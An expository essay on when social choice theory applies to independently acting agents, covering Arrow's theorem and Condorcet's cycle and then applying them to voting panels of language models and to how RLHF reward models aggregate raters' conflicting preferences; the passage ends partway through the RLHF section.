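# When social choice theory applies to systems of separately acting agents, and when it does not

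## What social choice theory studies, and the claim that it needs a collective decision

Social choice theory studies how the preferences, judgments or welfare levels of many individuals combine into one result for the group. Voting is its best-known subject, but economists also use it to compare distributions of income, and computer scientists use it to merge the lists that several search engines return for the same query. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that majority voting can produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others studied different voting methods one at a time, including Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and, in the nineteenth century, Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. The modern field dates from 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow considered all possible methods together and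 proved that none of them can satisfy a few modest conditions at once.

Drivers on a road, traders in a market, and programs sending data over the same cable each act for themselves, but the combined result affects all of them. Nobody in these systems chooses anything for the group. Whether that puts them outside the scope of social choice theory depends on what exactly the theory's results are about, and explaining that requires some definitions.

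### Profiles and the rules that combine them

Social choice theory starts with a finite set of individuals, numbered 1 to n, and a set X of alternatives, such as election candidates, tax rates, or complete descriptions of a possible society. Each individual i has a preference ordering Rᵢ, which ranks the alternatives in X from best to worst and allows ties. The ordering is complete, meaning that it covers every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if i ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then i ranks x at least as high as z. A profile is a list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ with one ordering for each individual. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective result to every profile in its domain, which is the set of profiles the rule has to handle.

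As Christian List points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions. If two people vote between two options and neither abstains, there are four possible profiles (combinations of votes). Each profile can have three results (the first option, the second, or a tie), so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible aggregation rules. With a third voter, there are 3⁸ = 6,561. These include majority rule, the rule under which the option with fewer votes wins, and many rules that nobody would write down. A system may therefore contain an aggregation rule in this sense even if nobody in it is following one.

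Arrow worked with social welfare functions, which are aggregation rules whose result is a ranking of all the alternatives. A social choice function gives back only a single chosen alternative. Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, have an example that shows both. Nine people must settle on one drink for lunch:

| | 4 Dutchmen | 3 Germans | 2 Frenchmen |
|---|---|---|---|
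| Best | milk | beer | wine |
| Middle | wine | wine | beer |
| Worst | beer | milk | milk |

Under plurality rule, where the drink with the most first places wins, they get milk. If they instead eliminate the drink with the fewest first places and count again, wine goes out, the Frenchmen's votes pass to beer, and beer wins. If they compare the drinks in pairs, wine beats beer by 6 to 3 and milk by 5 to 4, so wine wins. The three social choice functions therefore pick three different drinks from the same profile. The pairwise comparisons also yield a full ranking (wine, beer, milk), which is what a social welfare function returns and is useful if the top choice is unavailable. Many authors, including Brandt and colleagues, let a choice function return several winners when there is a tie, then pick among them with a coin toss or a fixed order.

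### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting worked nicely on the lunch. It does not always. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives like this:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A should therefore rank above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority voting gives no consistent ranking here, even though each voter has one. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same other alternative.

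Is this a fault of majority voting, or of something wider? Arrow's answer takes the form of five conditions on a social welfare function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them in the shape they have settled into since his book:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The function gives a result for every possible profile, however odd. With three people and three alternatives there are 13 possible orderings each (counting ties), so 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
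- **Social ordering.** The result is always a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everybody strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. If their opinions about some other alternative z change, the order of x and y stays put.
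- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the social ones, whatever everybody else prefers.

With more than two alternatives, Arrow proved, no social welfare function meets all five.

Most people find independence the hardest of these conditions to grasp, and familiar voting methods violate it most often. Under Borda's method, each voter's favourite of four alternatives gets four points, the next three, and so on. List's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fifteen-voter example in which z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then swaps y and x at the top of her list and z and w at the bottom. No voter has changed her preference between x and z, yet x now wins by 52 to 51. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence and all of Arrow's other conditions except social ordering, which Condorcet's cycle violates.

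A common proof that no rule can avoid Arrow's result uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The proof then shrinks that group to one person in two steps.

A group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y, meaning that society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, even when everyone outside it disagrees. Let the members rank x above y above z, and let the outsiders all put y on top and rank x and z however they please. Society then ranks x above y (because the group is decisive) and y above z (because everyone agrees), so by transitivity it ranks x above z. By independence, the social ranking of x and z can depend only on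 how people rank those two options, and the outsiders could rank them either way. The group is therefore decisive for x over z as well. Similar arguments with other triples cover the remaining pairs.

The other move shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the group is split into two parts, A and B. Everyone in A ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, everyone in B ranks them y, z, x, and everyone outside the group ranks them z, x, y. Both A and B prefer y to z, so society does too. If society ranks x at least level with y, then it ranks x above z, which only A wanted. By independence, society ranks x above z whenever opinion on that pair divides this way, and because decisiveness over one pair extends to every pair, A is decisive for everything. If society instead ranks y above x, only B wanted that, so B is decisive for everything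 by the same reasoning. The population is finite, so repeating this step with the smaller decisive group eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

The profile in the shrinking move is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of single voters. The same pattern that makes majority rule fail also forces every other rule that meets the remaining conditions to give power to somebody.

Arrow did not think all five conditions fit every case. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule does not need to handle altruists. Restricting preferences in this way sometimes makes majority rule work. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each of an odd number of voters has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that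 pairwise majorities then never cycle. Asking only for winners instead of a full ranking does not necessarily avoid Arrow's result. Brandt and colleagues state a version of the theorem for choice functions. It replaces the social ordering with a requirement that choices from a smaller menu agree with choices from a larger one.

Arrow later defended the requirement that a group have a ranking on the ground that its choice should not depend on the path it takes to get there. In the three-voter cycle, suppose a committee first picks a winner from {A, B} and another from {B, C}, then holds a final between the two winners. It ends up with A. If it starts from {A, C} and {B, C} instead, it ends up with B. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever drew up the agenda decided the outcome.

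### One agent, several agents, the group

Social choice theory applies most naturally to committees and agendas, but comparing it with neighbouring disciplines helps show how it could apply more widely. In *Social Choice Theory as a Foundation for Multiagent Systems*, a short 2014 paper, Endriss distinguishes three disciplines by the question each one addresses. Decision theory deals with one agent facing nature, and its question is "what is good for this agent?" Game theory keeps that agent's point of view, but part of nature now consists of other agents with their own plans, so the question becomes "how can this agent do well, given that others try too?" Social choice theory considers all the agents together, and its question is "what is good for this group?"

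To illustrate the differences, suppose two firms each run a program that sends a large file every evening over the same cable. Each program can send at full or half speed, and neither knows what the other will do. The results are as follows.

| | Second program at full speed | Second program at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| **First program at full speed** | both files take 2 hours | first file 40 minutes, second 3 hours |
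| **First program at half speed** | first file 3 hours, second 40 minutes | both files take 1 hour |

The table is a game form, a rule that turns the separate actions of several agents into an outcome. It does not include anyone's preferences. Adding each firm's preferences over the four outcomes makes it a game.

Suppose each firm only wants its own file to arrive soon. If the other program sends at full speed, a firm's file takes two hours at full speed and three at half speed. If the other program sends at half speed, the file takes forty minutes at full speed and an hour at half speed. Full speed is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that serves an agent at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. Both programs send at full speed, and both files take two hours. This is an equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone.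 Both firms would have preferred that both programs send at half speed, because each file would then have taken one hour.

The firms' preferences can change while the table and the cable stay the same. If each firm needs *both* files before it can start work, only the later arrival matters. Full speed is still the best reply to full speed (two hours instead of three), but half speed is now the best reply to half speed (one hour instead of three). Neither firm has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, one better for both firms than the other.

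Ballots are actions too, so a voting rule is also a game form. At the lunch, if the three Germans all claim that wine is their favourite, plurality rule selects wine instead of milk. Gibbard's theorem, discussed later, addresses how far this generalises beyond voting. Less obviously, a game form can sometimes yield an aggregation rule. The cable example has no ballots, but the game form and the selfish firms' preferences together determine the outcome. If the same held for every pair of preference orderings the firms might have, there would be a function from profiles to outcomes, which is the definition of an aggregation rule. This doesn't quite work for the firms that need both files. They have two equilibria, so their preferences alone leave the outcome open, and something else, perhaps habit or luck, has to settle it.

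### Deciding and evaluating

Social choice theory can be used in two different ways to address Endriss's question about what is good for the group. The procedural use is to study or design the rule by which a group decides, as when a committee wants to know which voting method to adopt. The evaluative use is to judge which of several outcomes is better for the group, however those outcomes come about.

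The two firms sharing the cable illustrate the evaluative use. If each firm wants its own file soon, both prefer the outcome where each file takes one hour to the one where each takes two, so the one-hour outcome ranks higher by weak Pareto. A network engineer can make this judgment and redesign the cable accordingly, even though no one voted and neither program submitted a preference.

Reference works describe the field as covering both collective decisions and social evaluation. List's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with "collective decision procedures and mechanisms", which sounds purely procedural, but his central questions include how to rank social alternatives in an order of welfare. He also distinguishes aggregation rules used as voting methods from those used as methods of social evaluation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "collective decision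 making and evaluation" together. In the glossary of the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory*, aggregation rules turn information about preferences into relations "interpreted as" collective preferences, without specifying who interprets them that way.

The distinction affects how much Arrow's theorem proves. His framework uses only people's rankings. It excludes how strongly someone prefers x to y and whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss, because Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". This restriction is reasonable for an election, since a ballot can hardly collect more than a ranking, but it is severe for evaluation. Amartya Sen argued that someone ranking states of society may be justified in using richer information, and may even need to. Once comparisons of welfare between people are allowed, some rules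 satisfy the analogues of all Arrow's conditions. Two well-known candidates are ranking outcomes by total welfare and ranking them by the welfare of the worst-off person.

How much a bare ranking leaves out is clear from a story in the entry on Arrow in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Peter is filthy rich and Paul is destitute, and someone proposes to move a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter against. Now reverse their fortunes and propose the same transfer, from Peter, who is now the poor one, to Paul. Paul is for it again and Peter against. If preferences are the only thing that may count in comparing two states, the two proposals must come out the same. Few people think they should. (Arrow's independence condition does not by itself force this conclusion. It takes a stronger condition, one that treats all pairs of alternatives with the same pattern of preferences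 alike.)

So whether social choice theory applies to a system can depend on the part of the theory in question. A theorem about rankings could be irrelevant where a welfare comparison is needed.

### The claim, and what can be said for it

The view that the theory needs a collective decision can now be put as an argument with two premises:

1. The results of social choice theory concern aggregation rules.
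2. A system of separately acting agents contains no aggregation rule.
3. So the results do not bear on such a system.

This is a reconstruction and doesn't quote anyone. In an older, similar dispute, Arrow counted the market among the ways a society makes social choices, and the economist James Buchanan disagreed.

One could reply that an aggregation rule is only a mapping from preferences to outcomes, and that one exists wherever outcomes depend on preferences in a regular way, whether or not anybody set it up. On that reading, the premise that separately acting agents have no aggregation rule looks false for many systems, including the cable with its two selfish firms, provided the same regularity would hold for the other preferences they might have had.

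But a defender of the claim has a decent answer, based on the purpose of Arrow's conditions. Arrow imagined people looking for a procedure before they know what anyone prefers. That is why the rule must handle all 2,197 profiles even though only one will occur, and why it makes sense to require that its results at different profiles fit together. In a system that nobody designed, nobody was ever looking for such a procedure. Ian Little, an early critic of Arrow, made a related complaint in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new order should correspond to the old one in any particular way. He was criticizing Arrow's whole approach to welfare, but his complaint seems to have more force where no one has chosen a rule.

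The formal conditions can also hold or fail without meaning what their names suggest. The encyclopedia entry on Arrow describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. Because he always agrees with his neighbour, and two out of three is a majority, the committee prefers whatever Zelig strictly prefers. On the profiles that can arise, he is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, although he controls nothing and the committee is fully democratic. A defender of the claim can say that if we identify aggregation rules by looking only at mappings, we can correctly prove that there is a dictator and still learn nothing worth knowing about who has power.

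This answer isn't decisive either. Preference profiles that never occur can matter even when everyone's actual preferences are known. One reason is sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs a result depends on and can be as useful for designing a cable as for designing a constitution. The Zelig example also depends on restricting the preferences people can have. Without that restriction, an Arrovian dictator gets his way even when everyone else wants the opposite, which is harder to dismiss as an accident.

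### Endriss's case for the opposite view

Endriss argues nearly the reverse of the claim. Multiagent systems consist of several autonomous agents, such as computer programs or robots, that coordinate, cooperate and compete. He writes that there are clear parallels with the way people interact in a society, so methods that economists and political theorists developed for people should also be useful for software. He reviews three such methods from social choice theory.

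The review begins with fair division, the allocation of goods among agents. Designers of multiagent systems have mostly looked for the allocation with the highest total utility. Endriss thinks this is right in some settings, such as when the utilities are revenue that all goes to the system's owner. If the agents represent separate clients, the owner may care more about treating each client fairly, and social choice theory has several precise definitions of fairness. In a made-up example, three possible allocations give two agents utilities of (12, 1), (8, 4) and (5, 5). The first has the highest sum (13), the second has the highest product (32), and the third has the highest minimum (5). The product is known as Nash social welfare, and Endriss describes this criterion as something of a compromise between the other two. He also gives envy-freeness as a criterion, meaning that no agent values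 another's share above its own.

The next method is voting, for example by agents that have to choose a plan to carry out together. The last is judgment aggregation, for agents that must agree on which statements are true. Suppose three robots consider whether the door is open, whether the corridor is empty, and whether both are true. One accepts all three statements, another accepts only that the door is open, and the third accepts only that the corridor is empty. Two of the three then accept that the door is open, and two accept that the corridor is empty, but two deny that both are true. The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each robot's own judgments are consistent. This problem is closely related to Condorcet's cycle.

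The parallel with human society answers the claim less well than it seems to, because it would equally support using game theory, which also came out of economics and also deals with interacting agents. The argument needs to show that the agents decide as a group, not just that they interact. In two of the three methods, the example includes a collective decision, because the robots must settle on a single plan or on a common view of the corridor. Brandt and colleagues also move from interaction to group decision when they say that if we view a multiagent system as a "society" of software agents, we need mechanisms for aggregating their views so as to make collective decisions. That is true if there are collective decisions to make, so someone who holds that social choice theory needs a collective decision could accept it and still ask about agents that merely compete.

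Fair division is the strongest part of Endriss's case, because it doesn't require a group to decide anything. Any allocation can be judged as good or bad, including one that the agents reached by grabbing. Someone does have to judge it, though, and in his examples that is usually the designer.

Google's PageRank algorithm is an intermediate case. It rates a web page's importance by the links that point to it, and gives more weight to links from important pages. Brandt and colleagues describe this as an election in which the pages are both the voters and the candidates, and they report that researchers have used the comparison to characterise different ranking algorithms by the conditions each one satisfies. The people who made the links acted separately and for their own reasons, and weren't voting. There is still an aggregation rule, written in code, but it is debatable whether that rule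 belongs to the web or to Google.

### Four questions to put to a system

The PageRank example suggests that the question "does social choice theory apply?" is too broad to answer usefully. It divides into four narrower questions, each bearing on a particular premise of the claim.

1. **Is there a shared outcome?** An aggregation rule needs a collective result to deliver. At the cable there is one, the pair of delivery times, because neither firm can fix its own time alone. Two firms with a cable each would have only two private outcomes side by side, and whether such a pair counts as one social outcome is open to dispute. This tests the premise that separately acting agents have no aggregation rule: with no shared outcome, that premise holds straight away.

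2. **Are there inputs?** There must be preferences, judgments or welfare levels for a rule to combine, one for each individual. Actions are not automatically any of these. A program that sends at full speed because its author never wrote a half-speed setting reveals nothing about what anybody wants. This tests the same premise from the other end.

3. **Does a rule link them?** The result has to depend on the inputs through a function, covering profiles that might have occurred as well as the one that did. This is the most direct test of the premise that the system contains no aggregation rule. It is also where the two senses of "rule" come apart, since a regular dependence may exist where nobody adopted a procedure. The firms that need both files show how it can fail, with one profile and two equilibria.

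4. **Who uses the result, and as what?** A group may treat it as its own decision, binding on all its members. An outsider may treat it as an evaluation. Or nobody may use it for anything. This tests the premise that the theory's results concern aggregation rules, or more exactly an "only" hidden inside it. The conclusion follows only if the results concern *nothing but* rules at work within the system itself. An engineer who ranks the four outcomes at the cable applies a rule from outside, to a system that may contain none.

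## Panels of language models that vote

A panel of language models answers a question by vote. A program sends the question to several instances of one model, or to several different models, then applies a rule such as "take the most frequent answer" to produce the system's output. A language model's output is partly random, so several runs on a hard question often give different answers. Builders hope that the most frequent answer will be better than a typical single one.

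The four questions are easy to answer here. The panel has one output, and the inputs are the instances' answers. The rule is a few lines of code that can handle any combination of answers, and whoever runs the system treats the result as the system's decision. Social choice theory therefore applies here even for someone who believes it needs a collective decision. The formal theory applies even if five runs of one model don't count as five individuals, because a profile only needs five entries. But whether they count as individuals matters a great deal for how much the vote is worth.

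### The rules that builders chose

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together. In the most common arrangement, which they call dictatorial, a single agent with a title such as leader, judge or commander has the last word. Plurality voting was the other common choice, and every system that voted used it (they count majority voting and unanimous agreement as versions of plurality). One system maximised a total of utilities. The rest, such as simulations of social life and production lines where each agent hands its work to the next, made no collective decision or did not specify one.

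These "dictators" are not quite dictators in Arrow's sense, because a judge that reads the other agents' answers may change its own. The same software can therefore contain two different aggregation rules, depending on when one takes the profile. If the profile consists of the answers before the judge reads them, the output can depend on every agent's answer. If it includes the judge's answer after reading them, the judge is a dictator by construction.

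Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare current agent systems with three decades of earlier research on multiagent systems. They write that the new systems "rarely implement explicit aggregation or strategic reasoning mechanisms", and their summary table marks social choice and voting as "Not used". This is their judgement and not a count. Taken literally, the table conflicts with the survey, where plurality voting was common. "Rarely" is easier to defend, because many systems settle matters through a judge or a fixed chain of tasks. (It also concerns explicit aggregation only, which leaves out whatever aggregation of people's ratings went into training the models.)

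### What a different voting rule changes

Endriss gives an example that shows why relying on plurality might be a mistake. Seven agents rank three alternatives, which could be plans to carry out together:

| | 2 agents | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | x | x |
| Worst | z | z | y |

Under plurality, z wins with three first places to two each for x and y, but the other four of the seven agents rank z last. Under Borda's method, which here gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, x wins with 9 points to 6 each for y and z. In pairwise votes, x also beats y by 5 to 2 and z by 4 to 3. Endriss calls x the intuitively "right" winner.

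Zhao and colleagues built a voting module, GEDI, to find out how often this happens with real models. Ten agents running on the same model each ranked the options of a multiple-choice question without seeing each other's ballots, and the module applied several voting rules to the rankings. The baseline was one ballot picked at random. The researchers tested eight models, now long superseded, on three sets of exam-style questions.

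Plurality voting helped some models a lot, raising GPT-4's score from 75.6% to 82.5% and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 65.9% on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Several larger open models barely improved (Qwen 1.5 110B went from 72.8% to 72.9%). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, GPT-4 gained less than one percentage point under any ranked voting rule. Three agents were often enough to get most of the benefit.

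The choice among ranked rules mattered much less than the decision to vote. GPT-4 scored 81.9% on MMLU under Borda and four other ranked rules, slightly below its score under plurality. Borda's largest lead over plurality was 2.3 points, for Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro. Profiles like Endriss's are probably rare when the voters are copies of one model that mostly agree. Plurality also held up well when the researchers replaced some of the ten agents with random voters. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four were random.

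When one agent read all ten ballots and then made the decision, GPT-4 scored 82.1%, about the same as with voting, but Llama 3 8B dropped from 45.0% to 36.5%. The method is also fragile, since GPT-3.5 fell to 36.9% when the deciding agent saw random ballots instead of the real ones.

### Voting, consensus and debate

GEDI's agents never talk to each other, but many systems let them. In multi-agent debate, each agent sees the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds before a final vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared nine debate set-ups with a plain majority vote on the agents' initial answers. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best debate set-up, and 76.9% with a plain vote. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

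With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the plain vote scored 99% and the debate set-up with the best overall average scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, both average about 73%. With Llama, voting still leads by more than 2 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. Suppose an agent's belief consists of weights, 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and it gives the right answer with probability 7/10. Each round it sees five answers, its own included, and adds one to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If all five agents start from the same weights, it can expect 3.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones. Its weights then become 10.5 and 4.5 on average, which is still 70% for the right answer. Any one debate may drift towards the truth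 or away from it, but the expected belief stays put. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

The weak point of this model is its assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, debate should improve accuracy. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which fits the model. An exception was professional medicine, where agents with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% accuracy through debate and 82.4% through voting.

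Agents can also finish a discussion by consensus, talking until enough of them agree, with no separate ballot. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three agents expert roles and changed only the decision rule. They report that with Llama 3 8B, voting did 13.2 points better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks.

According to the paper's appendix, two-thirds of the larger number comes from a set of murder mysteries where the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. Llama 3 70B doesn't have this problem, and with it consensus does slightly better than voting on the mysteries. Voting leads by about 13 points on a reading-comprehension test with both models. On the third reasoning task, there is almost no difference between voting and consensus with the smaller model and a difference of about a point with the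 larger one.

Approval voting, which lets an agent vote for any number of answers, did badly because the agents tended to approve nearly everything. On MMLU, 59% of the discussions still had no winner when time ran out. This problem has little to do with the formal properties of approval voting.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *L-MAD*, using yes-or-no questions about whether an article of Japanese law supports a given statement. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

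| Model | Best result without a discussing panel | Consensus | Ranked vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that consensus suits stronger models and voting suits weaker ones. That may be right, but there were only 264 questions in total, and some scores varied by several points between runs. Most of the differences between consensus and voting are small, and I would give little weight to which scored higher if both studies had not found that adding agents tended to help while adding rounds of discussion tended to hurt.

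### Why a majority can beat its members

The usual explanation for the benefit of voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in the same 1785 work as his cycle. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of voters choosing between two options. The voters must be equally reliable, right more often than not, and independent of each other. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

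If n voters are each independently right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right 92% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter. For example, if five voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

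Language models break the independence condition. If all five voters always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes partly correlated errors, using a model in which a common factor influences every voter. In this model, adding voters eventually stops helping. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the correlation between their underlying scores is 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of about 77%, however large the panel.

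Measurements on real panels show how much this can cost:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best judge alone.
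- *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all running on one model but with different inputs. Their individual scores were between 84.7% and 86.7%, and the majority scored 87.7%. Independent classifiers with the same scores would have reached about 94%.

The theorem also helps explain why discussion can hurt accuracy. Discussion may make agents err together without changing their average accuracy, and the majority is then less likely to be right. Llama 3.1 8B alone answered well over half of the yes-or-no legal questions correctly, so a vote among independent copies should not have been less accurate than the single model, but the panels that held discussions were. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 3.3 points on one reasoning benchmark when each agent had to draft its own answer before seeing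 any others, and by 7.4 points when communication was restricted further.

The best threshold for a vote depends on how the voters' errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models and used it to choose how many votes an approval should require when false approvals and false rejections are not equally harmful. A majority's size also affects how likely it is to be right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right as a group 94% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6, which is no better than two advisers who agree.

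### Arrow's theorem does not rule out a best answer rule

Social choice theory clearly applies to a panel that votes, but not every theorem in the field is relevant. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) treats each agent's solution as its preference and the system's answer as the aggregate, and infers from Arrow's theorem that "an optimal decision-making process does not exist".

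This does not follow. In the same review, problem-solving mostly means answering benchmark questions that have correct answers, so a rule can be judged by how often its output is right. Five agents answering a question with four options can give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of answers, so there are 4¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Because that number is finite, at least one rule has the highest expected accuracy for a given set of models and mix of questions. Finding such a rule requires knowing how the models err, which is a statistical problem that Arrow's theorem does not address.

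The best rule for combining models' answers may well violate Arrow's conditions. On questions of Colombian law, following the best single model is more accurate than taking a majority vote of all fifteen. Arrow's conditions exclude this rule as a dictatorship, because one voter decides the outcome whatever the others say. A dictatorship would wrong the other voters in an election, who have a claim to be counted, but the fourteen less accurate models have no such claim when the question is what the law is.

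Requiring independence of irrelevant alternatives can also prevent a panel from choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose Endriss's seven rankings are answers to a factual question, the agents err independently, and x, y and z are equally likely beforehand. If each agent ranks the right answer first with probability 1/2, and second or last with probability 1/4 each, then given these rankings z is right with probability 1/2, and x and y with probability 1/4 each. Plurality makes the best choice, z, but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

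Now suppose the agents are good at discarding wrong answers but poor at choosing between the remaining two, so that each ranks the right answer first 45% of the time, second 45% and last 10%. Then x has about a 99% probability of being right, because z could only be right if four of the seven agents had ranked the right answer last. Borda makes the best choice here. The profile is the same in both cases, so which rule chooses best depends on how the agents err.

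The example with equal chances of second and last place also shows that a rule satisfying independence would discard evidence. In that example, the ranking z, x, y is evidence for z over x, but the ranking y, z, x is not, although both place z above x. A rule that ignores the position of y when comparing z and x cannot use this difference.

Tillmann could make the weaker claim that no single rule is best for every task and every model. The experiments support this claim, and Arrow's theorem adds no further support. He also writes that benchmark performance can show which mechanisms are better or worse, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem ruling out a best one.

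Some problems of aggregation remain even when there is a right answer. Endriss's three robots each held a consistent view of the door and the corridor, but their majority judgments contradicted each other, so those judgments could not all be true. He mentions two remedies: choosing the consistent set of judgments closest to what the agents said, or adopting the judgments of the agent that best represents the group. One can again measure which remedy gives more accurate reports.

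Arrow's theorem matters more when the agents represent people who want different things. Dignum and Dignum describe calendar agents that must agree on a meeting time. There is no correct time, so if the majority preferences among the times form a cycle, testing the agents for accuracy will not help them choose. An agent could also submit only its user's favourite time, to force the others to accept it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that tests with predetermined answers do not cover such decisions, and suggest a benchmark that would measure how well a panel's result represents its members' preferences.

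## One model trained on many people's ratings

Developers usually release one chatbot for everybody, although people disagree about how it should answer. The most common way to take their views into account is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Developers don't ask the raters to vote or to say what the group should do, but training produces a single model from conflicting ratings, so it must resolve the conflicts.

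### How ratings become behaviour

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer shows a rater two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better, then pools the answers from many raters across many prompts. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the rater's identity.

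The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives every response a score r. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the pooled choices as probable as possible.

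Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores.

The reward model combines the raters' conflicting preferences into one set of scores. If three raters prefer y to z and two prefer z to y, the scores cannot agree with all five. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single shared opinion. That is reasonable when raters make mistakes on a factual question, but when they want different things, fitting the scores amounts to choosing between their preferences.

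### The majority's favourite comes second

Suppose five raters rank three responses from best to worst. Three rank them a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same example with favourite colours.) Each rater compares every pair, which makes fifteen comparisons in total. The last column gives the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model.

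| Pair | Raters' choices | Share for the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers a to each of its rivals. But a has 6 wins in total, b has 7 and c has 2, and the fitted scores are about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c. The reward model therefore puts b first, as the Borda count does. It also wrongly predicts that most raters will prefer b to a.

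Slightly raising the score of response a improves the model's fit if a has won more comparisons than the model predicts, and worsens it if a has won fewer. So at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score also has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

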